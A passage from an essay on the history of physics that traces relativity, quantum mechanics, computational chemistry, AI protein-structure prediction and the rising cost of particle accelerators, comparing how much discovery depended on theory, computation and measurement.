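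Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the ether wind in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and recombined them. If an arm has length L and the Earth's speed is v, a round trip along the wind takes (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²), while a trip across it takes (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²). The difference is tiny, but it should have moved the pattern of light and dark bands by several tenths of a band as the apparatus turned. The shift they saw was far smaller and showed no sign of the Earth's motion.

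Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, follows the attempts to explain this. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed, as George FitzGerald had independently, that bodies shrink along their direction of motion through the ether. The required shrinkage is about 6 centimetres for the whole Earth. In 1895 Lorentz also introduced a "local time" for moving systems, and by 1904 he had reached, apart from an undetermined scale factor, the formulas that now carry his name:

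x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

They convert the position x and time t of an event into the values x′ and t′ for someone moving at speed v.

In 1898 Poincaré asked how anyone could know that two distant clocks agree. He proposed synchronising them with light signals, on the convention that light takes equally long in both directions. In 1900 he showed that moving observers who do this arrive at Lorentz's local time. In 1904 he stated as a general principle that no experiment can reveal uniform motion. In 1905 he fixed the scale factor in Lorentz's transformations by requiring that two successive transformations combine into a third of the same kind. But he and Lorentz still distinguished local time from the true time of the ether.

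Albert Einstein, then a patent examiner in Bern, removed the distinction in 1905. He started from two assumptions: the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion, and so is the speed of light in empty space. Lorentz's formulas follow from these with little more than school algebra. Two speeds u′ and v now combine as

u = (u′ + v) / (1 + u′v/c²)

so for u′ = c the answer is c again, whatever v is. The ether had nothing left to do.

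Einstein's step to special relativity needed no new instrument. He opened his paper with a magnet and a coil of wire, equipment Faraday had used in 1831. The current in the coil depends only on their relative motion, yet textbooks gave one explanation for a moving magnet and another for a moving coil. Einstein did not cite Michelson and Morley, though he mentioned failed attempts to detect motion through the ether. Earlier instruments mattered more to Lorentz, whose theory had to account for the negative results one by one.

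At first, physicists could not have used better measurements to decide between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories, because, as Djajadikerta points out, both fitted the known data about equally well. Einstein's theory took less work to extend. Lorentz derived the shrinkage of moving objects from assumptions about the forces that hold matter together, whereas Einstein's argument also applies to forces that nobody had yet discovered.

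Djajadikerta thinks Einstein benefited from being an outsider with no attachment to the ether. Einstein lacked a university post, but Giacomini's evidence suggests that he was well informed. In December 1901 he asked a former classmate to send him Lorentz's recent work. In February 1905, a journal for which he wrote reviews printed a summary of Lorentz's 1904 results. His access to the journal suggests that he read the summary, but does not prove it. Either way, most of the mathematics was in print before he finished the theory, and someone else would probably have completed it within a few years.

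Belief in the ether misdirected much research after 1887. Physicists tried to detect an ether wind using light and charged plates hung from a wire, and they built theories of matter to explain why they had failed to find it. As late as 1904, Poincaré conceded that the ether might prove useless but preferred to keep it for the time being. Some of this work was useful, since Lorentz found his transformation formulas while defending the ether. The same inherited model had helped Maxwell find the displacement current term in 1861, and it became a hindrance only when physicists began asking a different question.

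### Was relativity available earlier?

Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, used to say that alert scientists could have reached relativity by pure logic soon after Newton. In *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*, de Lange and Raab (2026) defend this claim with a derivation that does not start from light. They begin with the ordinary rules for converting positions between two observers in relative motion, x′ = x − vt and x = x′ + vt′, which together imply that both observers measure the same times and lengths. They then allow lengths to differ by multiplying each right-hand side by the same factor γ(v), and require that space be uniform, that no direction be special, and that neither observer be privileged. The result is Lorentz's formulas with an unknown constant V² in place of c².

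Eighteenth-century mathematicians could have done the algebra, and Galileo had stated the relativity principle in 1632. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz had rejected Newton's absolute space. The method also had a precedent in the work of the Italian mathematician Girolamo Saccheri, who in 1733 denied one of Euclid's postulates, hoping to reach a contradiction, and instead found parts of non-Euclidean geometry. De Lange and Raab conclude that Lindemann's claim "seems well-founded".

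It holds for the formulas but not for the theory, because logic alone does not determine the value of V². If V² is infinite, γ is 1 and Newton's mechanics is exactly right. Nothing known in 1750 counted against this. A clock moving at the Earth's orbital speed would lose about a sixth of a second a year, and the best clocks then drifted by more than that within days. De Lange and Raab take their value from Fizeau's 1851 experiment, which showed that flowing water carries light along at only part of the water's speed. Einstein's rule for combining speeds gives this result directly. De Lange and Raab also show that the attraction between parallel electric currents, which André-Marie Ampère studied in the 1820s, requires V² to be positive and finite. But a physicist of the 1820s would have needed a reason to connect magnetism with clocks and rulers, which Maxwell's theory later provided.

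Waldemar von Ignatowsky published the first derivation of this kind in 1910, five years after Einstein's paper, when the answer was already known. Relativity could more plausibly have been discovered early in the late 1880s. By then physicists had Maxwell's equations, Hertz's experiments on electromagnetic waves and the Michelson–Morley result. In 1887 Woldemar Voigt even published a transformation that differs from Lorentz's only by a scale factor, though he did not draw Einstein's conclusions about time. The avoidable delay was therefore probably closer to twenty years than two hundred.

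### Gravity as geometry

Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out. Maxwell tried in 1865 to treat gravity as a field like electricity, but gave up because the field's energy came out negative. Poincaré proposed in 1905 that gravity travels at the speed of light and sketched a corrected law of attraction.

In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. The mass in Newton's law of motion measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, while the mass in his law of gravity determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments had always found the two masses equal, and this equality explains why all bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein turned it into the equivalence principle, under which no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. The principle implies that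 gravity bends light, since a beam crossing an accelerating room appears to curve. The equality had been known for more than two centuries, so Einstein did not need to measure it himself.

By 1912 Einstein suspected that gravity was a curvature of space and time together. He did not know the mathematics for this, and he asked an old classmate, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann directed him to a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had introduced in 1854 and that others had since developed into a method of calculation. It measures the separation ds between neighbouring points by

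ds² = Σ g_μν dx_μ dx_ν

In ordinary flat space this reduces to Pythagoras's theorem. In Einstein's theory the g's are ten numbers that vary from place to place, and together they replace Newton's single gravitational potential.

De Lange and Raab quote the physicist Wolfgang Rindler, who wondered what would have happened if Riemann himself had thought of gravity as the cause of curvature. The English mathematician William Clifford suggested in 1876 that matter might curve space, but curved space alone could not have explained gravity. A thrown ball and a bullet that leave the same point in the same direction follow different paths, whereas a curved space has only one straightest path in each direction. Both paths can be straightest only if the geometry includes time, an idea that came from special relativity.

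Riemann's work spared Einstein from inventing the geometry, but he still had to learn it and find the right equations. He said that special relativity was "child's play" by comparison. In 1913 he and Grossmann published equations that were wrong. Einstein had considered something very close to the correct ones the year before and rejected them, partly because he thought that they failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. With his friend Michele Besso he tested the 1913 equations on Mercury, and they gave 18 arcseconds a century instead of the 43 that Newton's law had left unexplained. He kept them for two more years. In the autumn of 1915 he found that they also failed for rotating systems, and in November he replaced them with

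G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes curvature and the right side the matter and energy that cause it.

A week before he published that final form, Einstein had the answer for Mercury. Each orbit should turn by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is Mercury's average distance from it and e is the eccentricity of the orbit. This comes to about 0.10 arcseconds, and over Mercury's 415 orbits a century it adds up to 43. He could do the calculation quickly because he reused the method that he and Besso had worked out for the failed equations.

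The bending of starlight was a new prediction, and testing it meant waiting for an eclipse. Light that grazes the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911 from the equivalence principle alone. A German expedition went to the Crimea to test the earlier, incorrect value in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned its members before they could make the measurement.

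During the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, the Sun was in front of a bright star cluster, and British astronomers photographed the stars from Brazil and from Príncipe, off West Africa. They compared the stars' positions with photographs taken when the Sun was elsewhere, to measure how far the Sun deflected the starlight. The best plates from Brazil gave 1.98 arcseconds, and the few usable ones from cloudy Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to Einstein's 1911 prediction, but the astronomers set its plates aside because its focus had changed during the eclipse. Others remeasured those plates in 1979 and got 1.55. The telescopes were ordinary, and most of the time and money went on waiting and travel. Gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916, needed a new kind of instrument, and physicists did not detect one until 2015.

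## Quantum mechanics, from quick discoveries to costly calculations

Kelvin's second cloud concerned equipartition, the rule that heat energy divides equally among all the ways a system can move. Light inside a hot oven can vibrate at infinitely many frequencies. If the rule held for light, every vibration would have the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant, and the oven would contain infinite energy.

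Küçük (2025), in *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics*, describes the two formulas that physicists were using for this light, one of which worked at long wavelengths and the other at short ones. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found a single formula that fitted the whole range. It gives a vibration of frequency f the average energy

E = hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1)

where h is a new constant. At low frequencies this is almost exactly kT. At high frequencies it falls towards zero. For visible light in an oven at room temperature, hf is about 80 times kT, and the formula gives about 10^−33 of the energy that equipartition does, which is why a cold oven doesn't glow.

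Planck found the formula before he could explain it. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) group it with Kepler's laws of planetary motion in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, because both fitted the data without a principle behind them. Later that year Planck found a derivation, but it worked only if energy came in steps of size hf, and he regarded the steps as a convenience for the calculation. In 1905 Einstein argued that light itself comes in packets of that size. He had noticed that the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of high-frequency light depends on its volume in the same way as the entropy of a gas of separate particles, so he could use a result from the theory of gases.

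The Danish physicist Niels Bohr applied the steps to atoms in 1913. In his model of hydrogen, the electron can circle the nucleus only on certain orbits, with energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy suited to atoms), where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom gives out light when the electron jumps to a lower orbit. This reproduced the pattern of hydrogen's spectral lines, for which Johann Balmer had found a numerical rule in 1885. Arnold Sommerfeld then turned Bohr's idea into a general recipe: solve the problem with ordinary mechanics, and keep only the motions for which

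∮ p dq = nh

The left side adds up momentum p times each small change in position q around one complete orbit. The recipe let physicists apply two centuries of planetary theory to atoms. But they often had to guess how to use the recipe. Küçük quotes the historian Max Jammer, who called the theory of those years "a lamentable hodgepodge".

### The trouble with helium

Helium has a nucleus and two electrons, which makes it a three-body problem, so physicists had to guess at a regular pattern for the electrons' motion. Gimeno and Xipell (2025) list five such guesses in *Blurred orbits and blurred particles*. Bohr put the electrons on opposite sides of one circle. The chemist Irving Langmuir had them swing back and forth along two arcs, reversing whenever their repulsion stopped them. In a later proposal, they moved on two circles at an angle to each other, timed so that they never collided.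 John Van Vleck calculated in 1922 that removing one electron should take 20.7 eV in this last model. Bohr's arrangement gave 28.8 eV. The measured value was 25.4 eV at the time and is now 24.6 eV.

In 1923 Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, in Göttingen, used astronomers' perturbation methods to examine a whole family of orbits rather than continue guessing at single ones. None matched the spectrum, so they concluded that either the quantum conditions were wrong or electrons do not obey the laws of mechanics.

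Physicists therefore lost confidence in Bohr's model about ten years after he proposed it, whereas they had tried for half a century to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's law. They probably gave up sooner because the error was larger. Van Vleck's figure was wrong by nearly a fifth, which is much harder to blame on an unseen cause than Mercury's discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century.

### A new mechanics from old parts

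In the summer of 1925 Heisenberg gave up on orbits, which nobody could observe, and worked with the frequencies and strengths of spectral lines. Each line belongs to a pair of states, the one the atom leaves and the one it enters. An electron's position therefore became a table of numbers x_mn, with one entry for each pair. A jump from state m to k followed by one from k to n has the same overall effect as a jump from m to n, and this led him to a rule for multiplying two tables:

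(xy)_mn = Σ_k x_mk y_kn

Under this rule xy and yx are usually different. Born recognised the multiplication of matrices, which mathematicians had worked out in the 1850s. With Pascual Jordan he found that momentum and position obey

pq − qp = h/2πi

where i is the square root of −1.

Paul Dirac, a student in Cambridge, saw how to reuse much more. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010) quotes the lesson he took from Heisenberg, that the equations of classical mechanics were sound and only the mathematical operations for getting results out of them had to change. He showed that the difference xy − yx corresponds to the Poisson bracket, an expression physicists already used in Hamilton's form of mechanics. Anyone with a problem written in Hamilton's form could now translate it into quantum mechanics, often almost mechanically, so physicists didn't have to build the new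 theory one problem at a time.

Wolfgang Pauli soon derived the hydrogen spectrum from the matrices. *The Dirac equation* (2025) notes that he needed some extra assumptions, and that many physicists found the mathematics unfamiliar. Enrico Fermi, one of the most able of them, did not fully understand quantum theory until he read a different version, which the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger began to publish in early 1926.

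Schrödinger started from Louis de Broglie's suggestion that a particle with momentum p has a wavelength h/p. Bohr's allowed orbits are then those around which the wave fits a whole number of times. Hamilton had noticed in the 1830s that the equations for particles resemble those for rays of light, and since rays are an approximation to waves, Schrödinger looked for the wave equation that particle mechanics might approximate. For one particle of mass m, he found

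−(h²/8π²m)(∂²ψ/∂x² + ∂²ψ/∂y² + ∂²ψ/∂z²) + Vψ = Eψ

Here V is the potential energy, E the total energy and ψ (psi) the wave function, whose squared size gives the probability of finding the particle at each place. A wave that stays near the nucleus is possible only for certain values of E, much as a stretched string can produce only certain notes. Physicists had long used equations of this kind for strings, drums and organ pipes. The two versions turned out to be equivalent, so Schrödinger's added no physics, but it made the theory much quicker to learn.

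Heisenberg himself used Schrödinger's waves when he returned to helium in 1926. Its spectrum contains two sets of lines that seem to belong to two different gases. If one electron is in state a and the other in state b, their joint wave function can be

a(1)b(2) + b(1)a(2) or a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)

because no experiment can tell which electron is which. Heisenberg showed that the two combinations have different energies and that, to a good approximation, an atom can't pass from one to the other by emitting light. Each combination produces one set of lines.

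The energy needed to remove an electron took longer. The simplest calculation with the new mechanics was no better than Van Vleck's.

| Year | Method | Energy to remove one electron from helium (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Bohr's model, both electrons on one circle | 28.8 |
| 1922 | Van Vleck's calculation with crossed orbits | 20.7 |
| 1927 | New mechanics, simplest allowance for repulsion | 20.4 |
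| 1927 | New mechanics, wave function with one adjustable number | 23.1 |
| 1929 | New mechanics, wave function with several adjustable numbers | 24.6 |
| | Modern measurement | 24.6 |

The new mechanics gave physicists a reliable way to improve an answer, whereas those who had disliked their answer for helium under the old mechanics could only try another arrangement of orbits. The energy of any trial wave function is never lower than the true energy of the atom's lowest state, so a physicist can add adjustable terms, search for the lowest result and know that each reduction brings it closer to the true energy. Egil Hylleraas, a Norwegian, did this on a mechanical desk calculator to get the 1929 result.

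### Eight years of results

Between 1925 and 1933, physicists used quantum mechanics to explain many phenomena, most of which had already been measured.

| Year | Result | Evidence already available |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Spectra of hydrogen and helium | Decades of measured spectral lines |
| 1927 | The chemical bond | Measured strength of the bond in hydrogen gas |
| 1928 | Radioactive decay by tunnelling | A rule of 1911 linking the energy and rate of decay |
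| 1928 | The source of magnetism in iron | Measured temperatures at which magnets lose their magnetism |
| 1928 | Dirac's equation for fast electrons | Electron spin and small splittings of spectral lines |
| 1928–31 | Band theory of solids | Measured electrical resistance |
| 1932 | The positron | None: it took new photographs of cosmic rays |

Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained the bond by applying Heisenberg's treatment of helium to two hydrogen atoms. When the electrons can exchange places, one of the two joint wave functions has a lower energy than the separate atoms, so the atoms stay together. Their wave function gave a bond strength of about 3.1 eV, while the true value is 4.7 eV. By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had come within about 1 per cent, using a wave function with thirteen terms.

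Tunnelling solved a puzzle about uranium. The alpha particles that leave its nucleus have too little energy to climb over the barrier that holds them in. In quantum mechanics, the wave function doesn't stop at a barrier but shrinks inside it, and the chance that a particle gets through is roughly

exp( −(4π/h) ∫ √(2m(V − E)) dx )

with the integral taken across the barrier. Because the energy E is inside an exponential, a small change in it has an enormous effect. Alpha particles from polonium-212 have about twice the energy of those from uranium-238, and polonium-212 has a half-life of 0.3 microseconds, compared with 4.5 billion years. George Gamow explained the pattern in 1928, as did Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon independently.

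Heisenberg's exchange energy also explained why iron is magnetic. Ordinary magnetic forces between neighbouring atoms are about a thousand times too weak to keep them aligned at several hundred degrees. Exchange is electrical in origin and much stronger, and it physically explained the coupling J that Ising had assumed.

Felix Bloch asked how an electron could travel through a metal past so many atoms. He found that in a perfectly regular crystal the electron's wave can pass every atom without scattering. The mathematics is essentially what George Hill had used in the 1870s for the motion of the Moon, since both problems involve a force that repeats at regular intervals. The electron's allowed energies form bands with gaps between them. In 1931 Alan Wilson used the gaps to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others don't. In an insulator, the electrons completely fill a band and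 have no nearby energies to move into.

Dirac set out to write an equation for the electron that agreed with special relativity. Berry (1998), in *Paul Dirac*, explains that the simplest suitable wave had four components instead of one. The electron's spin and magnetism, which physicists had added as separate assumptions, followed from the equation. So did unwanted solutions with negative energy. By 1931 Dirac had interpreted these as signs of a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson photographed the track of this particle, the positron, in 1932 while studying cosmic rays, but he was not testing Dirac's idea.

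Berry also recounts a less successful prediction. In 1931 Dirac showed that if an isolated magnetic pole exists anywhere, electric charge must come in equal units, which it does. Nobody has found such a pole, and Dirac later called the theory "just a disappointment". In both cases physicists used elegant mathematics to work out what to look for, but they needed measurements to learn which prediction was right.

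Dirac remembered these years as a kind of game. Anyone who solved one of the little problems could write a paper about it, and it was easy "for any second-rate physicist to do first-rate work". By the 1970s, he thought, it had become very difficult "for a first-rate physicist to do second-rate work". He said this in lectures during a visit to Australia and New Zealand in August and September 1975, published as *Directions in physics* (Dirac, 1978). The web page *quote Dirac* transcribes the passage.

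This is one man's memory of his own best years, half a century later, and it leaves out the people who tried and got nowhere. But the results in the table support its first part. Nobody had more than a few months' start on anyone else, so there was little to learn. The new rules narrowed the search for ideas, the first problems were small enough to solve with pencil and paper, and other people had already made the measurements. A new framework could keep discovery this easy only until physicists had worked through the unexplained data and moved on to larger atoms and molecules.

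### Known laws, unsolvable equations

Dirac described the next difficulty in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* of 6 April 1929, in a passage reproduced on a University of Rochester lecture page. He wrote that physicists now completely knew the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". In the next sentence, which people often omit when quoting the passage, he called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

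Dirac was slightly too confident about the laws. He thought relativity didn't matter in ordinary chemistry, but relativistic effects give gold its colour. He was right that applying the laws exactly leads to equations too complicated to solve.

N particles that can each be in one of two states, such as the up and down spins of the Ising model, have 2^N possible arrangements. A classical system is in one arrangement at a time, so N numbers describe it. A quantum system can be in a combination of all the arrangements at once, so an exact description needs a number, called an amplitude, for each one. Three particles need 8 amplitudes. Fifty need about 10^15, which would fill about 18,000 terabytes of memory. Each additional particle doubles the total, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only about ten more particles.

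Electrons in molecules are harder to model, because each can be in many places. Suppose a chemist records a wave function at only ten points along each direction of space. That takes 10³ numbers for one electron, 10⁶ for the two in helium, and 10³⁰ for the ten in a water molecule.

Newton's three-body problem has no general formula, but a computer can easily follow fifty bodies step by step because each new body adds only six numbers to the description. In quantum mechanics, the description becomes too large to write down as particles are added. Walter Kohn, an Austrian-born American physicist, called this the exponential wall.

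The wall applies to exact descriptions of arbitrary states, but most molecules that chemists care about are in fairly simple states. In 1928 the English physicist Douglas Hartree began to treat each electron as moving in the average electric field of the others. Describing ten electrons then takes ten functions of three coordinates, or about 10^4 numbers on the same coarse grid. But each electron's motion also depends on where the others are at each moment, which an average field leaves out. For helium, an improved version of Hartree's method gives a total energy of −77.9 eV, while the true value is −79.0 eV. The error is 1.4 per cent, or 1.1 eV, but chemists often need energy differences to within about 0.04 eV to predict how fast a reaction will go.

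More accurate methods account for how electrons avoid one another, but they take more computation. With coupled cluster, which many chemists treat as a standard, the work grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

### Density functional theory

Kohn helped develop density functional theory, which takes less computation. It replaces the wave function of all the electrons with their density, n, the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. The density depends on three coordinates, however many electrons there are.

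In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that, for a system in its lowest energy state, the electron density is in principle enough to determine the energy, even though it contains much less information than the wave function. Suppose that two different arrangements of nuclei, A and B, gave the same electron density. B's wave function is the wrong one for A, so using it there must give an energy above A's true minimum, and the same holds with A and B swapped. Adding the two inequalities makes the sum of the two energies less than itself, which is impossible. Each density therefore belongs to only one arrangement of nuclei, which in turn determines the energy.

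The proof gives no formula for the energy. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a practical way to approximate it. They wrote the energy as

E[n] = T_s[n] + ∫ V n d³r + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

- T_s is the energy of motion of imaginary electrons that have the right density but don't affect one another.
- ∫ V n d³r is the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei.
- E_H is the ordinary electrical repulsion of the electron cloud.
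- E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, including the way in which electrons dodge one another.

A chemist starts with a guessed electron density and works out the average field it produces. A computer then solves a separate Schrödinger equation for each imaginary electron in that field, adds up the resulting densities and repeats the cycle until the density stops changing.

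Only the exchange-correlation energy, E_xc, is unknown, and the simplest way to estimate it reuses earlier calculations. Physicists calculate E_xc, with great effort, for a uniform gas of electrons at a range of densities. Chemists then treat each small region of a molecule or crystal as if it were a piece of that gas. David Ceperley and Berni Alder published the most widely used calculations for the gas in 1980, and other people have since applied their numbers to metals, minerals and semiconductors.

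Going from 25 two-state particles to 50 multiplies the number of amplitudes in an exact quantum description by 34 million. In the usual versions of density functional theory, an approximate method, the work grows only as the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes eight times as long. Researchers now routinely use it to calculate the properties of materials with a few hundred atoms in the repeating unit.

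The theory is exact, but E_xc is a guess, and the common guesses fail in recognisable ways. They put silicon's energy gap, which matters for electronics, at about half its measured size. In some metal oxides, strong repulsion keeps electrons on their own atoms and makes the material an insulator, but the simplest version of the theory predicts a metal. The early versions also left out the weak attraction between separated molecules, and they tend to underestimate the energy a reaction needs to start. Hylleraas could add terms and know that he was getting closer to the right answer, but a more complicated formula for E_xc may do worse on a particular material, so chemists have to check it against experiments or calculations that take more computing.

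The results of these calculations have become training data for a further shortcut. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind, where he leads scientific research. The team trained it on about 20,000 stable materials found by experiment and 28,000 found by conventional computation. It proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli equates this with 800 years of scientific progress.

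That figure makes sense only as a count of candidates, measured at the old rate of finding them. Predicting that a crystal would be stable doesn't show whether anyone can make it or whether it would be useful, and Kohli says that laboratories must still synthesise and test the most promising ones. The calculations now cost very little, so laboratory work accounts for a larger share of the remaining cost.

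### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids, usually hundreds, that fold into definite shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, such as which molecules it can bind. Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein in a test tube and found that it refolded on its own. The sequence of amino acids, together with the laws of physics, must therefore be enough to determine the protein's shape.

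Chemists knew the laws of quantum mechanics, and later the amino acid sequences of proteins, but still couldn't calculate the proteins' shapes. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Real proteins don't pass through them all, since many fold within a fraction of a second. But a computer simulation of the atoms' motion has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^−15 seconds), so even one millisecond of folding takes 500 billion steps. By about 2010, a specially built supercomputer could simulate the folding of a few small, fast-folding proteins.

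Biologists measured the shapes instead. The main method is to grow a crystal of the protein, scatter X-rays from it and infer the positions of the atoms from the pattern. According to Kohli, a structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The results went into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained its second protein model, AlphaFold 2. Even at $100,000 each, those structures would have cost $17 billion.

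AlphaFold 2 depends on a second public resource, the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. Over millions of years such pairs tend to change together, so biologists can infer which parts of the chain lie close to each other by comparing thousands of related sequences.

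Two sites in a protein also tend to change together without touching if both touch a third site. Around 2010 several groups separated these indirect links from direct ones with a generalised Ising model, in which each site has 21 states (the 20 amino acids and a gap) instead of two. They inferred the couplings J from the observed pattern of states, and the strongest couplings pointed to contacts inside the protein.

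AlphaFold 2 learns such relations from examples. It first collects sequences related to the target sequence and aligns them. A neural network then exchanges information between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which comes to represent their relative positions. A final stage places the amino acids in space, and the whole process repeats several times so that each pass can improve on the last. Training compared the network's predictions with measured structures and adjusted its internal numbers to reduce the error. The main training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores and used the results of nearly fifty years of laboratory work.

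The test was CASP, a contest held every two years, whose organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins with measured but unpublished structures. Kohli says that DeepMind's first model led the field in 2018 but was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, on a scale where about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

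DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all that biologists have catalogued. Kohli reports that over three million scientists in 190 countries have used the predictions, which have saved many millions of dollars. The number of users is impressive, but it comes from the developer and is weak evidence of how many discoveries would otherwise have come later or not at all. Multiplying 200 million by the old price of measuring a structure would be no better as a guide, because nobody would have paid to measure most of these structures.

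The saving is clearer in a case from the contest, where Andrei Lupas's group in Germany had X-ray data for one protein but had failed for about ten years to work out its structure. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group did it in about half an hour. The experiment was still necessary, but the prediction let the group use data it had already collected, much as astronomers had used star charts and old sightings to find Neptune.

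Shalyt and colleagues point to a drawback of this approach. AlphaFold 2 makes predictions without an explicit law, and they compare it to ancient astronomers who forecast eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing about gravity. Such a model can be extremely useful, but it gives researchers less to reason with when it goes wrong. It is also less reliable than a law in new cases. Schrödinger's equation holds for molecules that nobody has made, whereas AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. Its first set of predictions for human proteins placed only 58 per cent of the amino acids with confidence, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict.

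Biologists also want to know many things that a single protein shape doesn't show. Kohli lists how proteins move and what they do as open problems. A later model, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs. But to find out whether a drug candidate binds tightly enough, or does harm elsewhere in the body, biologists still have to make it and test it, first in cells and animals and then in patients.

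## Particle physics and gravitational waves

Measurement has become an even larger share of the cost in particle physics than in biology. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897 with a glass tube, a vacuum pump, batteries and magnets. In 2012, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, needed a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets to find the Higgs boson.

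Thomson steered a beam of cathode rays with an electric field E and a magnetic field B. When the two forces balanced, eE = evB, so the speed v was E/B. He then used the amount that one field alone bent the beam to calculate the ratio of charge to mass, which was about a thousand times that of a hydrogen ion.

For the next fifty years physicists got most of their fast particles free. Ernest Rutherford inferred the atomic nucleus in 1911 from how alpha particles from a radioactive source bounced off gold foil. Physicists discovered the positron in 1932, the muon in 1936 and the pion in 1947 by studying cosmic rays, which arrive from space. Cecil Powell's group in Bristol found the pion in photographic emulsions, some of which had been left for weeks on a mountain in the Pyrenees. Quigg (2025) quotes Powell's recollection in *Perspectives and Questions*: "It was as if, suddenly, we had broken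 into a walled orchard".

Nobody can aim cosmic rays or choose their energy, and the most energetic ones are very rare. To study an uncommon process, physicists needed a dense beam of identical particles.

### From $25 to billions

Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley in California, found a cheap way to make one. A particle of charge q and mass m in a magnetic field B moves in a circle, completing

f = qB / 2πm

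turns a second. The speed does not appear in the formula, because a faster particle follows a larger circle and takes the same time. A modest voltage that reverses at this frequency can therefore push the particle again and again. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The First Cyclotron* (2002), Lawrence and his student M. Stanley Livingston used 1,800 volts in January 1931 to reach 80,000 electronvolts, which takes about 44 pushes. The device was 4.5 inches across. The Lawrence Hall of Science estimates that Lawrence's first model, mostly wire and sealing wax, cost about $25.

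The formula fails near the speed of light, where relativity makes particles harder to accelerate and they fall behind the alternating voltage. Engineers learned to change the voltage's frequency and the magnetic field as the particles sped up. They then learned to keep the particles in a narrow ring, which needs far less steel for its magnets than a solid disc does.

A larger saving came from colliding two beams. When a particle of mass m and energy E hits a similar one at rest, most of the energy carries the debris forward, and only about √(2Emc²) is available to make new particles. A proton from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) carries 6,800 GeV (billion electronvolts). If it hit a stationary proton, 113 GeV would be available. When two such protons meet head-on, 13,600 GeV, or 13.6 TeV, is available.

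| Date | Machine | Energy | Cost in 2024 dollars | Main discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | First cyclotron, Berkeley | 0.00008 GeV beam | 500 | None |
| 1946 | 184-inch cyclotron, Berkeley | 0.38 GeV beam | 27 million | First artificial pions |
| 1954 | Bevatron, Berkeley | 6.2 GeV beam | 110 million | Antiproton |
| 1983 | Tevatron, near Chicago | 1,800 GeV collisions | 380 million | Top quark |
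| 2008 | LHC, CERN | 13,600 GeV collisions | 8 billion | Higgs boson |

These costs are approximate. The figure for the 184-inch cyclotron covers only the $1,225,000 in grants that allowed work to start in 1940, according to *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*. The machine first ran in November 1946, according to Berkeley Lab, after wartime spending on the magnet. The Tevatron figure excludes later upgrades. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) gives 6.5 billion Swiss francs for the LHC project, which reused the tunnel of an earlier collider.

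From the first cyclotron to the LHC, energy rose about 170 million times and cost about 16 million times. A dollar therefore buys roughly ten times as much energy as it did in 1931, but nobody can buy a useful amount for $500. Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a formula to the costs of 17 large facilities. With the coefficients in *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators* (2019), the cost in billions of 2014 dollars is

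C = 2√(L/10) + β√E + 2√(P/100)

where L is the length of the tunnels in kilometres, E the energy in TeV and P the electrical power in megawatts. For superconducting magnets β is 2. The formula is accurate to about 30 per cent. Its middle term rises from 7.5 billion at 14 TeV to 20 billion at 100 TeV, so seven times the energy costs less than three times as much.

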